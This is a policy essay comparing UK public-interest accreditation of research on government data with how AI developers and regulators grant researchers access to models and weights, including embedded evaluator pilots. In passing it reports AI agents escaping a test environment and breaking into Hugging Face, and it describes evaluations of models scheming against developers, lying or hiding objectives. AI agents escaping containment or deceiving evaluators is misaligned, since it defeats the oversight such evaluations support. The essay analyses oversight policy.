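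In September 2024 officials proposed rewording the condition, perhaps using "intelligent transparency", a set of principles for how government publishes the figures it relies on. The panel did not endorse the new wording. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 23 September 2024* (2024), members thought the wording needed to better cover researchers outside government, since they are most of the users. Members also wanted to avoid separate rules for government and to keep researchers from having unlimited discretion over what to publish.

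### The exception in the 2026 draft

The UK Statistics Authority's draft criteria would apply the same rule to all researchers, who would have to publish their outcomes "within a reasonable timeframe" and explain how they intend to engage stakeholders. The 2018 criteria ask only for a clear commitment to do so. The draft does not define a reasonable timeframe. It also drops the word "all" before "results or outcomes". This is probably not meant to let researchers choose what to publish, but keeping the word would be safer.

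In exceptional circumstances, the Authority could let researchers publish late, or leave out details that would jeopardise the research's contribution to the public interest. It would have to put the justification on a public register.

Research on fraud is probably the clearest case for omitting details. Suppose a team uses tax records to find which kinds of false claim HMRC's checks tend to miss. HMRC could use the findings to improve its checks, but if the team published a full description of the gaps, fraudsters could exploit them first. The team could publish its methods and its estimate of the money lost, but leave out the patterns that would help someone cheat. The register could record that the missing details concerned weaknesses in fraud checks.

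Hiding the failure of a minister's favourite programme would be much harder to justify. Publishing that result might embarrass the department, but it wouldn't make the research less useful to the public. The draft is stricter here than the panel was in 2022, because it allows researchers to omit details but not withhold their results altogether.

The rule on delays is looser. The draft requires exceptional circumstances for a delay but doesn't define them, and it sets no maximum length. A department could ask to hold back an awkward study until after an election, and if it kept getting extensions, the study might never appear. The Authority could prevent this by putting a new publication date on the register next to the reason for the delay.

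### Whether anyone checks that the benefit arrived

Researchers can publish their results without benefiting the public. The team studying zero-hours contracts, for example, could publish an excellent paper that no minister or council reads. The Authority does not appear to check routinely whether projects deliver the benefits applicants promised.

The processing environments also check outputs to guard against identification. According to the UK Statistics Authority, officials said in December 2021 that these checks were also a way to make sure results matched a project's accredited aims. But staff checking a table can't tell whether anyone will use it.

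In 2022, officials proposed sample checks on projects' scope. According to the UK Statistics Authority, these would have covered each of the criteria for projects, so they could in principle have included publication and public interest. However, officials designed the checks for live projects, most of which have not had time to benefit anyone.

The panel has sometimes heard about benefits directly. In December 2021 Elizabeth Fearon of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and Deirdre Hollingsworth of the University of Oxford described their project on the spread of Covid-19. They had reported to SAGE, the group of scientists that advised the government during the pandemic. Their work offered lessons about when testing and tracing people's contacts is most effective. Members were delighted and asked them to write about the work publicly.

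This is good evidence that the scheme can support useful research, because the researchers could name the people who received their findings. But it is a poor guide to the typical project, because government advisers urgently needed research on Covid-19 in 2021, and the panel heard about its impact from the researchers themselves.

In the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel five years delivering research*, Paul Boyle, the panel's chair, reviewed its first five years. Boyle wrote that the impact of the research "is clear", but named four topics as examples, such as the effects on children when a parent goes to prison, without mentioning what the researchers found or who acted on it.

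The figures in the review mostly measure volume and speed. At the time of the review, the panel had accredited more than 240 projects in 2025, and officials took an average of 0.63 working days to review the simpler ones. Boyle didn't say how many projects had published anything, and the Authority does not appear to have released that figure elsewhere. The total number of projects is also uncertain. Boyle put it at more than 1,300 in 2025, while the Authority's 2026 consultation put it at nearly 1,300, perhaps because only Boyle's figure includes projects on the older gateway.

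There are good reasons not to demand proof of benefit from every project. A study may influence policy only after many years, and it is hard to show that ministers would have decided differently without it. Demanding proof would also encourage researchers to exaggerate their influence or avoid questions with no immediate use. Some of the six grounds, such as replicating earlier research, don't depend on anyone making a decision.

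A more modest check would avoid most of these problems. The Authority could take a random sample of 100 projects that it accredited at least five years ago, and find out how many published their results and how many met the stakeholders they had promised to meet. This would estimate each share to within about ten percentage points. Processing environments could help by identifying projects from which no results had left the facility.

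If the Authority found that researchers had not published, it would have little power over the finished project. It could withdraw the project's accreditation for breaching the code of practice, but the team would no longer need the data. It would have more influence over the researchers' next project, because they need personal accreditation to work on it and can lose that for disregarding the code. Reviewers could also ask applicants what became of their earlier projects before accrediting a new one.

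## How requests for access to AI models are judged now

No public body accredits research on AI models the way the Authority accredits research on government data. Researchers who want more access to a closed model than paying customers get must usually ask its developer, which decides how much to give.

### What researchers ask for

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. White-box access need not include a copy of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* has a name for the arrangement in between: *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses "de facto white-box" for access that lets evaluators run any process on a model without copying its parameters. The table combines the two schemes:

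| Access | What the researcher can do | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs | Basic tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities of possible next words and some activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt), or fine-tune the model (train it further) on chosen examples | More precise estimates of capabilities, and attempts to bring out hidden behaviour |
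| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model, including all its activations, while the weights stay with the developer | Most interpretability research |
| Full white-box | Hold the weights | All of the above, without the developer's supervision |

Even black-box access can go well beyond what customers get. A developer might let evaluators read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) or switch off the filters that block dangerous prompts. It might also give them access to a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

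The risks grow with deeper access. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use next-word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and could use deeper access to reconstruct some of its weights. They think developers can probably manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. Neither precaution helps once a researcher has a copy of the weights, because the developer has no reliable way to take it back.

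### Which work needs which level

An evaluator can test for dangerous capabilities by asking a helpful-only model questions and having experts grade the answers. But a poor answer proves little, because a better prompt might have produced a good one. Fine-tuning the model for the task gives a better idea of the most it could do, so a serious capability evaluation may need grey-box access.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access helps with three kinds of audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out each one. They then varied how far into the model a probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was. The results differed a lot by task:

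- To estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries and a larger probe helped more than seeing inside the model.
- To detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one, access to the internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, the first internal layer that the probe could see was crucial, and deeper layers added little. With kinds of lie that were absent from the probe's training, more access did not always help.

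The first two experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. But the results suggest that some requests for internal access are negotiable. A developer could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but someone checking whether the developer is cheating would have good reason to refuse that offer.

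Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another could only query the model. The first team found the model's hidden objective and the second did not. This is good evidence for deeper access in general, but because the first team had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell how much each helped.

Interpretability research needs a model's internals almost by definition. Researchers could instead study an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and hope that the findings also apply to closed ones. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how well such stand-ins work, using eleven models. In their main experiment, each model answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the researchers measured how strongly it preferred one answer:

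> **ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)**

They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much this preference changed:

> **Δℓ = ℓ(whole prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)**

A large change after a sentence is deleted means that the sentence mattered to the model's answer. For each pair of models, r² is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight line can predict from the other's. Between open and closed models, the median r² was 0.67 for the preferences but only 0.40 for the effects of deleting sentences. Two models can therefore agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the passage.

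This supports requests to study the closed model itself. However, the same experiment suggests that deeper access may not always be more informative. Attention patterns, which record how a model's layers draw on different words, were very similar across open models but predicted almost none of the sentence effects in closed ones (median r² below 0.01). Those effects can be measured by deleting sentences, which requires no access to the model's internals. Chlenski and colleagues recommend a "principle of least privilege", under which researchers comparing models should use no more access than they need to support their claim. This is close to the UK rule that a project's data must not exceed what the project needs.

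According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), open weights are enough for many interpretability questions, but research on how training data affect a model's behaviour often also needs the data or checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training.

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A researcher with a copy of the final weights could not study those procedures or the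 earlier stages of development.

### Developers' ordinary terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access to AI models as ordinary users, and that evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for more.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give researchers free use of their models. Anthropic says its programme is for research on AI safety and alignment, and OpenAI says its programme is for research on deploying AI responsibly and reducing its risks. The companies choose the recipients and do not appear to publish refusals. Little is at stake in these decisions, because successful applicants get credits for sending queries, not access to the models' internals.

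OpenAI normally gives outside assessors models intended for release, and provides deeper access "when the evaluations necessitate it", according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The examples it gave all concern safety, but it did not explain how it decides whether an evaluation is worth doing.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI released required assessors to get its written approval before publishing and to keep confidential anything they discovered by using unreleased models. OpenAI said the review was to check confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts did not limit it to those grounds.

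OpenAI has sometimes asked outsiders to review its methods instead of testing a model themselves. Before it released the gpt-oss open-weight models, it fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It decided that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this, so it asked outside reviewers to criticise the procedure and changed it in response. This seems sensible when the experiment is expensive, but reviewers who can't run the tests have to trust the results they are shown.

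Companies had begun to offer more access by early 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that February and March. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

### Anthropic's access for METR

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators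 place inside large banks.

The company's published criteria are about the evaluators, who need expertise in assessing advanced models, including in how evaluations can go wrong. They also need to be independent, so they "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating" or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria resemble the UK's conditions for accrediting researchers more than its conditions for accrediting projects.

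Anthropic says the programme is meant to make it publicly accountable for its decisions without publishing information that is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. But it does not appear to require METR to show that each inquiry would serve the public. This makes some sense, because evaluators with broad access may only discover what they should investigate after they start looking. The lack of such a requirement also makes Anthropic's choice of evaluator very important.

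Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. According to Сизов, Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the categories announced in October. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know the evidence has a large gap, but they have to take much of the reasoning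 on trust.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

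Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's criterion for access, which is again about need. Assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation requires. The first assessments must also fit a topic, namely alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. The four agreements differ considerably:

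| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with selected unreleased models, checkpoints and training data |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date | Checkpoints and monitoring records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
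| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Goodfire's assessment is the only one of these that centres on interpretability. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but thinks the assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The criticism is fair, since the main audience is inside OpenAI, but better monitoring of training could also benefit everyone else.

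Transluce has published the most informative terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

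Transluce also plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. That would be the closest any of these arrangements comes to a published list of refusals. It would improve in one respect on the UK panel's promise to publish reasons for rejections, because that promise doesn't cover refusals by data owners. But it would cover only requests from an organisation OpenAI had already let in, not those from evaluators the company never selected.

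Other restrictions limit what the public will learn. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, though the committee will receive an unredacted report. Apollo Research can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

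These agreements are still far more generous than the terms of the only outside investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Apollo's pilot will involve about 24 person-months, compared with 18 person-days for that investigation.

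### Public bodies

The bodies that run public research infrastructure mostly vet requests for computing time, not for access to developers' weights. The US National Science Foundation launched the pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot offers selected researchers computing power, datasets and some models, and its early calls favoured work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It lists the projects it supports but does not appear to publish refusals.

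Government institutes usually evaluate models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before release by agreement with developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a small but growing number of collaborations in which these institutes have tried deeper access, including to chains of thought and internal documents. The institutes still depend on the developer's timetable. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

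The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a higher standard for the companies that sign it. They should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The code does not specify what is appropriate, so Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability and white-box access for step changes. This approach bases access on how risky the model is, so it would not help a developer choose between two proposals to study the same model.

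The arrangements so far compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Stated test | Who applies it | Are refusals published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' free-use programmes | Research on safety or responsible use | The developer | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's 2025 terms for assessors | The evaluation needs the access | OpenAI | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's access for METR | Expertise and independence of the evaluator | Anthropic | Apparently not, but METR can comment on redactions |
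| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Alignment or safeguards, and need | OpenAI | Transluce will report declined requests |
| US research resource pilot | Fit with the themes of the call | Public agencies and their reviewers | Apparently not |

None of these has an equivalent of the UK's six public-interest grounds. The developers mostly consider a project's topic, what access it needs and who would carry it out.

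### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The closest legal precedent in technology is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to researchers whom a national regulator has vetted.

The research's only purpose must be to contribute to "the detection, identification and understanding of systemic risks in the Union" or to assess what platforms do to reduce those risks. Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. A study of whether a video app steers teenagers towards posts about self-harm would clearly qualify. A study of how slang spreads on the app probably would not, although it might meet the UK ground on understanding social trends.

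Besides meeting the purpose condition, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must show that they need the data they request and can protect it. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

The regulator, a Digital Services Coordinator, decides whether an application meets these conditions and then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. Either way, it must propose an alternative. A platform therefore can't refuse because it thinks the research is pointless or expects to dislike the findings. UK data owners have much more freedom to refuse.

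The European Commission adopted the detailed rules, a delegated act, in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October. Researchers apply through a central portal, and coordinators have 80 working days to decide whether to send a request to the platform. Coordinators also choose how researchers will get the data, which can be through a secure processing environment. Platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold so that researchers know what to ask for. Coordinators publish a summary of each request they send, but the rules do not appear to require the same for applications they reject.

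A decision on an application made on the first day could have taken until late February 2026, so the first results came from a separate part of Article 40, which covers data that are already public. Researchers request these data directly from the platform. The purpose condition is nearly the same, but the platform is the first to decide whether a project meets it.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. One of the three reasons was that X had put unnecessary barriers in researchers' way, including by banning eligible ones from collecting public data themselves. In October the Commission had also made preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. A clear purpose condition did not prevent these disputes, perhaps because the companies were deciding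 on access for research that could expose their own failings.

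## The UK criteria applied to requests for model weights

Unlike the UK scheme, AI developers do not ask researchers to show that a project would serve the public. Nobody appears to have proposed in print applying the UK criteria to requests for model weights. The translation and worked examples below are therefore new, and nobody has tried them on real applications.

The closest proposal is a review board for research access to AI models, which Liang, Bommasani and colleagues suggested in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022). A researcher would submit two or three pages on the project's goals, why they matter, the type of access needed and how to manage the risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would judge the project's scientific merit, importance and ethics. The developer could ignore the board's recommendation, but this would be publicly visible.

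In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) argue that an independent body, rather than developers, should vet researchers and authorise access. They think governments may have to require this by law, as the EU did for online platforms. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that regulators sort whole AI systems into tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work, without assessing individual research projects.

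### Translating the six grounds

| UK ground | Counterpart for AI research | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for public policy | Evidence for laws, regulations or safety standards on AI | Yes |
| Evidence for public services | Evidence for public bodies deciding whether and how to use an AI model | Yes, but such work rarely needs weights |
| Evidence for decisions that significantly benefit people in the UK | Evidence for decisions likely to significantly reduce serious harm from AI, wherever it occurs | Only if rewritten, because the limit to the UK fails |
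| Replicating, validating or challenging research, including official statistics | Replicating, validating or challenging a developer's safety claims or other AI research | Yes, better than any other ground |
| Significantly extending understanding of social or economic trends | Significantly extending understanding of how AI models work, behave or fail | No, it needs a new subject |
| Improving existing research or official statistics | Improving methods for testing, interpreting or controlling AI models | Only if rewritten |

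The replication criterion also suits requests for model weights, because a developer's safety report is a bit like an official statistic. Many people rely on it, and the organisation that produces it may care how the figures look. The UK wording also covers "proposed research publications", so an equivalent criterion for model weights could cover a safety report that a developer has drafted but not yet released.

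Limiting the test to the UK makes some sense for government data, since the people in the records live there and might expect to benefit. But people all over the world use the same AI models, and a stolen model could harm people anywhere. The counterpart also leaves out economic benefits. If they counted, almost any research that made models cheaper or more capable would qualify.

The criterion about understanding social or economic trends is the hardest to apply to model weights. A researcher who discovers how a model stores facts has learned nothing about such trends, so much interpretability research would fail the UK wording. Rewording the criterion to cover understanding of AI models would solve this, but nearly all AI research would then qualify. Research on poverty rarely helps anyone cause more of it, but learning how a model reasons can help an engineer build a more capable and perhaps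 more dangerous one.

### The other conditions

The requirement to comply with the law carries over, although export controls and cybersecurity law would matter more than data protection. The requirement to name and accredit all the researchers also carries over. The UK Statistics Authority's 2026 draft also requires accreditation for anyone who looks at the data to review the research before publication. This rule would be useful for AI, because otherwise a single approved project could expose a model to many unvetted colleagues.

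The transparency condition needs more work, because some findings about AI models would help people cause harm. The 2026 draft lets researchers leave out details only in exceptional circumstances, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities might need to do so routinely.

The UK ethics condition covers the use of personal information. An equivalent condition for model weights would require a plan for preventing misuse of the model and handling dangerous findings. Reviewers should also have to compare the possible harm with the benefit, which the UK criteria do not require. This omission matters more for weights than for data because the worst possible outcomes are much more harmful.

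The condition on data would become a condition on access, so the researcher would have to show that the access requested is suitable, necessary and proportionate. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (2023) uses a similar standard, "minimal sufficient access". Bucknall and Trager reviewed earlier research and interviewed AI researchers for the paper, and found that the access people need varies greatly by research area. If developers offered everyone the same package, some researchers would get more than they need and others too little.

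### Four proposals

Suppose four teams each ask for a copy of the weights of a developer's most capable closed model:

- A university team wants to find signs inside the model that it is deceiving the user.
- A nonprofit wants to repeat the developer's published test of how often the model refuses to help with cyberattacks.
- A research institute wants to "assess risks related to biological misuse". It gives no further details because they could be dangerous.
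- A start-up wants to test a way of compressing the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. It argues that this would let more safety researchers study advanced models.

The translated criteria would give roughly these results:

| Proposal | Best public-interest ground | Meets it? | Access that could answer the question | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of deception | Understanding how models behave | Yes | Reading and altering the model's internal activity on the developer's servers | Accredit, without a copy |
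| Repeating the safety test | Replication | Yes | The same version of the model, with the original prompts and settings | Accredit, without a copy |
| Biological misuse | Evidence for policy | Yes | Impossible to tell from the description | Return for more detail |
| Compression | Improving methods | Yes, unless reviewers doubt its main purpose | An open-weight model | Refuse access to the closed model |

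All four can pass on public interest alone, but none of them gets a copy of the weights.

Only the phrase "primary purpose" in the public-interest condition might stop the compression project. The start-up is right that researchers with little money would benefit from smaller models, but it could also sell the method to companies that want to serve more customers at lower cost. Reviewers would have to decide which purpose is primary, mostly from what the start-up has written, and they may not be good at telling safety research from other AI research.

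The original UK wording would sort these requests no better. The start-up could claim that its results would inform decisions that benefit the economy, and the university team would have to present its study of deception as evidence for policy.

The condition on access separates the compression project from the other three. A general compression method should work on many models, so the start-up can develop it on one whose weights are already public. If the start-up later needs to show that the method works on the closed model, it could send its code to the developer to run. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a similar proposal for audits, in which auditors write their code using a mock system, the developer runs it on the real one, and the auditors download the results.

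However, reviewers can't use this condition to detect disguised commercial work. The compression project fails because the team doesn't need this particular model, but a commercial project that did need it would pass. An excellent safety project would also fail if it could use an open model. The condition helps reviewers judge how much access a project needs, but not whether the project is good for the public.

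The UK panel has found broad projects difficult to accredit without more information, and the study of biological misuse has the same problem. The institute may be right to keep the details off a public register, but reviewers can't judge what access it needs, or whether its precautions are good enough, without knowing what it plans to use the model for. The institute could publish a general description and send the details in confidence to a few reviewers with the right expertise and security clearance.

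### Could weaker access answer the question?

Reviewers could apply the necessity condition by asking what finding the team hopes to report, then working out the least access to the model that could show whether the finding is true.

The university team needs to read the model's activations, and de facto white-box access lets it do this while the weights stay with the developer. The team may not need to see every layer, because deeper layers added little in Goyal and colleagues' experiment on detecting lies.

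Reading activations may not be enough, though. Suppose the team finds a pattern that appears in 90% of the model's lies and 5% of its honest answers. The pattern might be part of how the model deceives people, or it might only reflect the topics the team chose for the lies. To find out, the team could suppress the pattern and see whether the model lies less often.

This would require permission to alter the model's internal activity. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate this as the riskiest type of access. They call their ratings indicative and based them on published research and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google. Part of the risk is that someone could tamper with a model that other people use, but this mostly disappears if the team works on a separate copy that no customers use, hosted on the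 developer's servers. The team could still switch off the copy's safeguards and misuse it, so the developer would have good reason to log what they do.

The nonprofit should have asked for details of the developer's tests instead of the model weights. Suppose the developer says that its model refuses 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks. To check this, the nonprofit needs to know which requests the developer used, how it counted refusals, and whether it tested the released model or a special variant. The weights don't contain this information. Charnock and colleagues include full internal evaluation reports among the information that developers could share for this purpose.

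Harrington and Vermeulen add that anyone testing a released product should use the version the public uses, because a company might give researchers a slightly different model. The nonprofit therefore needs more documents and less access to the model than it requested.

The institute might get the wrong answer if it only asks the model questions, so it might need a helpful-only version or permission to fine-tune the model. A developer can offer both without handing over a copy of the weights.

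Alternatives to providing a copy of the weights work less well when researchers have good reason to distrust the developer. For example, results from a company's own servers are weak evidence about whether it secretly substitutes a better-behaved model during tests. Even then, the researchers may not need their own copy, because a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could hold one and run the tests for them.

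With weights, reviewers should look beyond what the project needs and consider whether the extra knowledge is worth the extra risk. Compared with secure access on the developer's servers, a copy is worth providing only if:

> **q × B > r × H**

Here q is the increase in the chance that the study gets the right answer, B is the value of that answer, r is the increase in the chance of a leak or misuse, and H is the harm that a leak or misuse would do. Suppose a copy raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 85%, and the chance of a leak from zero to 1%. Then the value of the right answer would have to be more than a fifth as large as the harm from a leak.

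Nobody can measure these quantities accurately, but the comparison shows why the decision should depend on the model as well as the project. If the model is old and less capable than ones anyone can download, a leak would do little harm, and a team could reasonably have a copy. If it is the most capable model in the world, hardly any study would be worth the risk.

Toh and Jain would similarly put a system offered for education in their frontier tier if it were as capable as a frontier model, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". Even if a good purpose makes the research more valuable, a leaked model would be just as dangerous.

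### How the risks differ from those of data

The main risk with government data is that someone will identify a person in the records. De-identification reduces this risk, but model weights have no real equivalent. A developer could try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject such as dangerous viruses, but then nobody could use that version to find out how dangerous the original is.

With weights, the risks are that someone steals the model or uses it to cause harm, and that the research itself produces dangerous knowledge. Checking outputs works well against theft. If the weights take up one terabyte and staff let researchers take out ten megabytes of results a day, smuggling out the weights would take about 274 years.

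The same check does little about dangerous findings, because a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might be one sentence long. Staff who check tables of government data can use simple rules, such as a minimum number of people in each cell. No such rule exists for findings about biological weapons, so the checker needs to know almost as much about the subject as the researcher.

Weights already cause problems for secure data facilities, because some researchers train AI models on personal data. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER* warns that trained models carry a higher risk of revealing personal data than ordinary statistics do. UK LLC, a secure facility for data from long-running studies of the population, doesn't let any AI model leave, because the weights could contain information about participants. A similar rule would suit the study of deception. The team could take out its charts and error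 rates, but any altered version of the model would stay on the developer's servers.

Approving a project's purpose also does little to prevent leaks, because a single misplaced copy can make the weights public even if every approved researcher has a good reason for wanting them. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

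In 2026, UK Biobank, a charity that supplies researchers with de-identified health data about its volunteers, found three listings offering its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site. The charity doesn't operate under the Digital Economy Act, but it does approve projects. According to UK Biobank (2026), all three listings were connected to approved projects. In two cases, someone who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's account. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

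The weak point was security. UK Biobank had moved most researchers to an online platform in 2024, but it had no system for checking what they took out of it. After the incident, it closed the platform until it could introduce such a system. A stricter public-good test would probably have made no difference, because the projects were not the problem.

For weights, the risk of a leak also grows with the number of approved projects. If 20 teams hold copies and each copy independently has a 1% chance of leaking each year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% in one year and 63% over five years. Reviewers who assess each project separately would see only a small risk each time. The UK test does not rank projects, so anyone using it to give out weights would need to add a limit on the number of copies and a way to choose among projects. Liang and colleagues' board would find this easier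 because its reviewers would judge how important each project is.

### What withdrawal could achieve

When a project loses its accreditation under the UK scheme, the facility closes the researchers' accounts, and they immediately lose access to the data because they never had a copy. Developers could cut off researchers who work on their servers in the same way, provided they close every account. Hurel and colleagues list access that continues after the authorised period as a security risk in itself.

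If the researchers have a copy of the weights, withdrawing access only means asking them to delete it. Toh and Jain point out that once the weights are downloaded, the developer can no longer monitor the model, limit its use, update its safeguards or shut it down. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200 of computing. A contract might not help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for military purposes although their licence prohibited this.

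UK Biobank has this problem with the data that researchers downloaded before 2024. It banned the investigators and institutions behind the three listings, so they can't get new data. For older copies, it plans to have researchers confirm that they have deleted data from finished projects, and to audit some of them. Audits can find forgotten copies but are unlikely to find deliberately hidden ones.

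Withdrawing approval cannot make researchers forget a dangerous discovery. The Authority would have the same problem if a researcher recognised a neighbour in the data, but that would harm one person, while a way around a model's safeguards could help thousands of people misuse it.

A ban would still be a useful deterrent if it applied everywhere. In its 2026 draft, the UK Statistics Authority says it may tell processing environments which researchers have lost their accreditation. AI developers could share a similar list, so that someone who broke one company's rules could not simply apply to another. They would need a fair appeals process, because a company might otherwise use the list to punish its critics.

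### The case for a purpose test

The best reason to ask about public good, as well as necessity and security, is that developers currently choose who gets to examine them. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that this lets companies favour research that matches their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. They also cite other researchers who found a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes.

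A purpose test would make this more visible, but would not end it while the developer's consent was still required. If the nonprofit's replication might embarrass the developer, the developer can currently decline without explanation, and nobody else need know that the nonprofit applied. If independent reviewers had already recorded on a public register that the project was in the public interest and needed only modest access, the developer would have to explain its refusal or look evasive. Liang and colleagues' proposal would achieve something similar by making it visible when a developer overrules the board.

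A public test might also give more people a say. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use advanced models are moving out of open politics and into national security. Governments will have to keep some of these decisions secret, but they can publish the general criteria. Over time, a register of decisions would show what the criteria mean in practice, much as court judgments do for a vaguely worded law. Liang and colleagues expect shared norms to develop this way, through a series of specific cases.

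### The case against

One practical objection is that reviews could take too long. A developer might replace a model within months, and some evaluations must happen in the few weeks before a release. If reviewers took the 80 working days that EU regulators have for requests to online platforms, they would often approve access to a model that had already been replaced.

UK officials took less than a day on average to review simpler projects in 2025, which suggests that review can be much faster. But they had years of precedents and familiar data. For urgent evaluations, it would be better to accredit a team in advance for a defined type of work. Harrington and Vermeulen similarly suggest ongoing access for tasks such as monitoring, instead of requiring a separate proposal each time.

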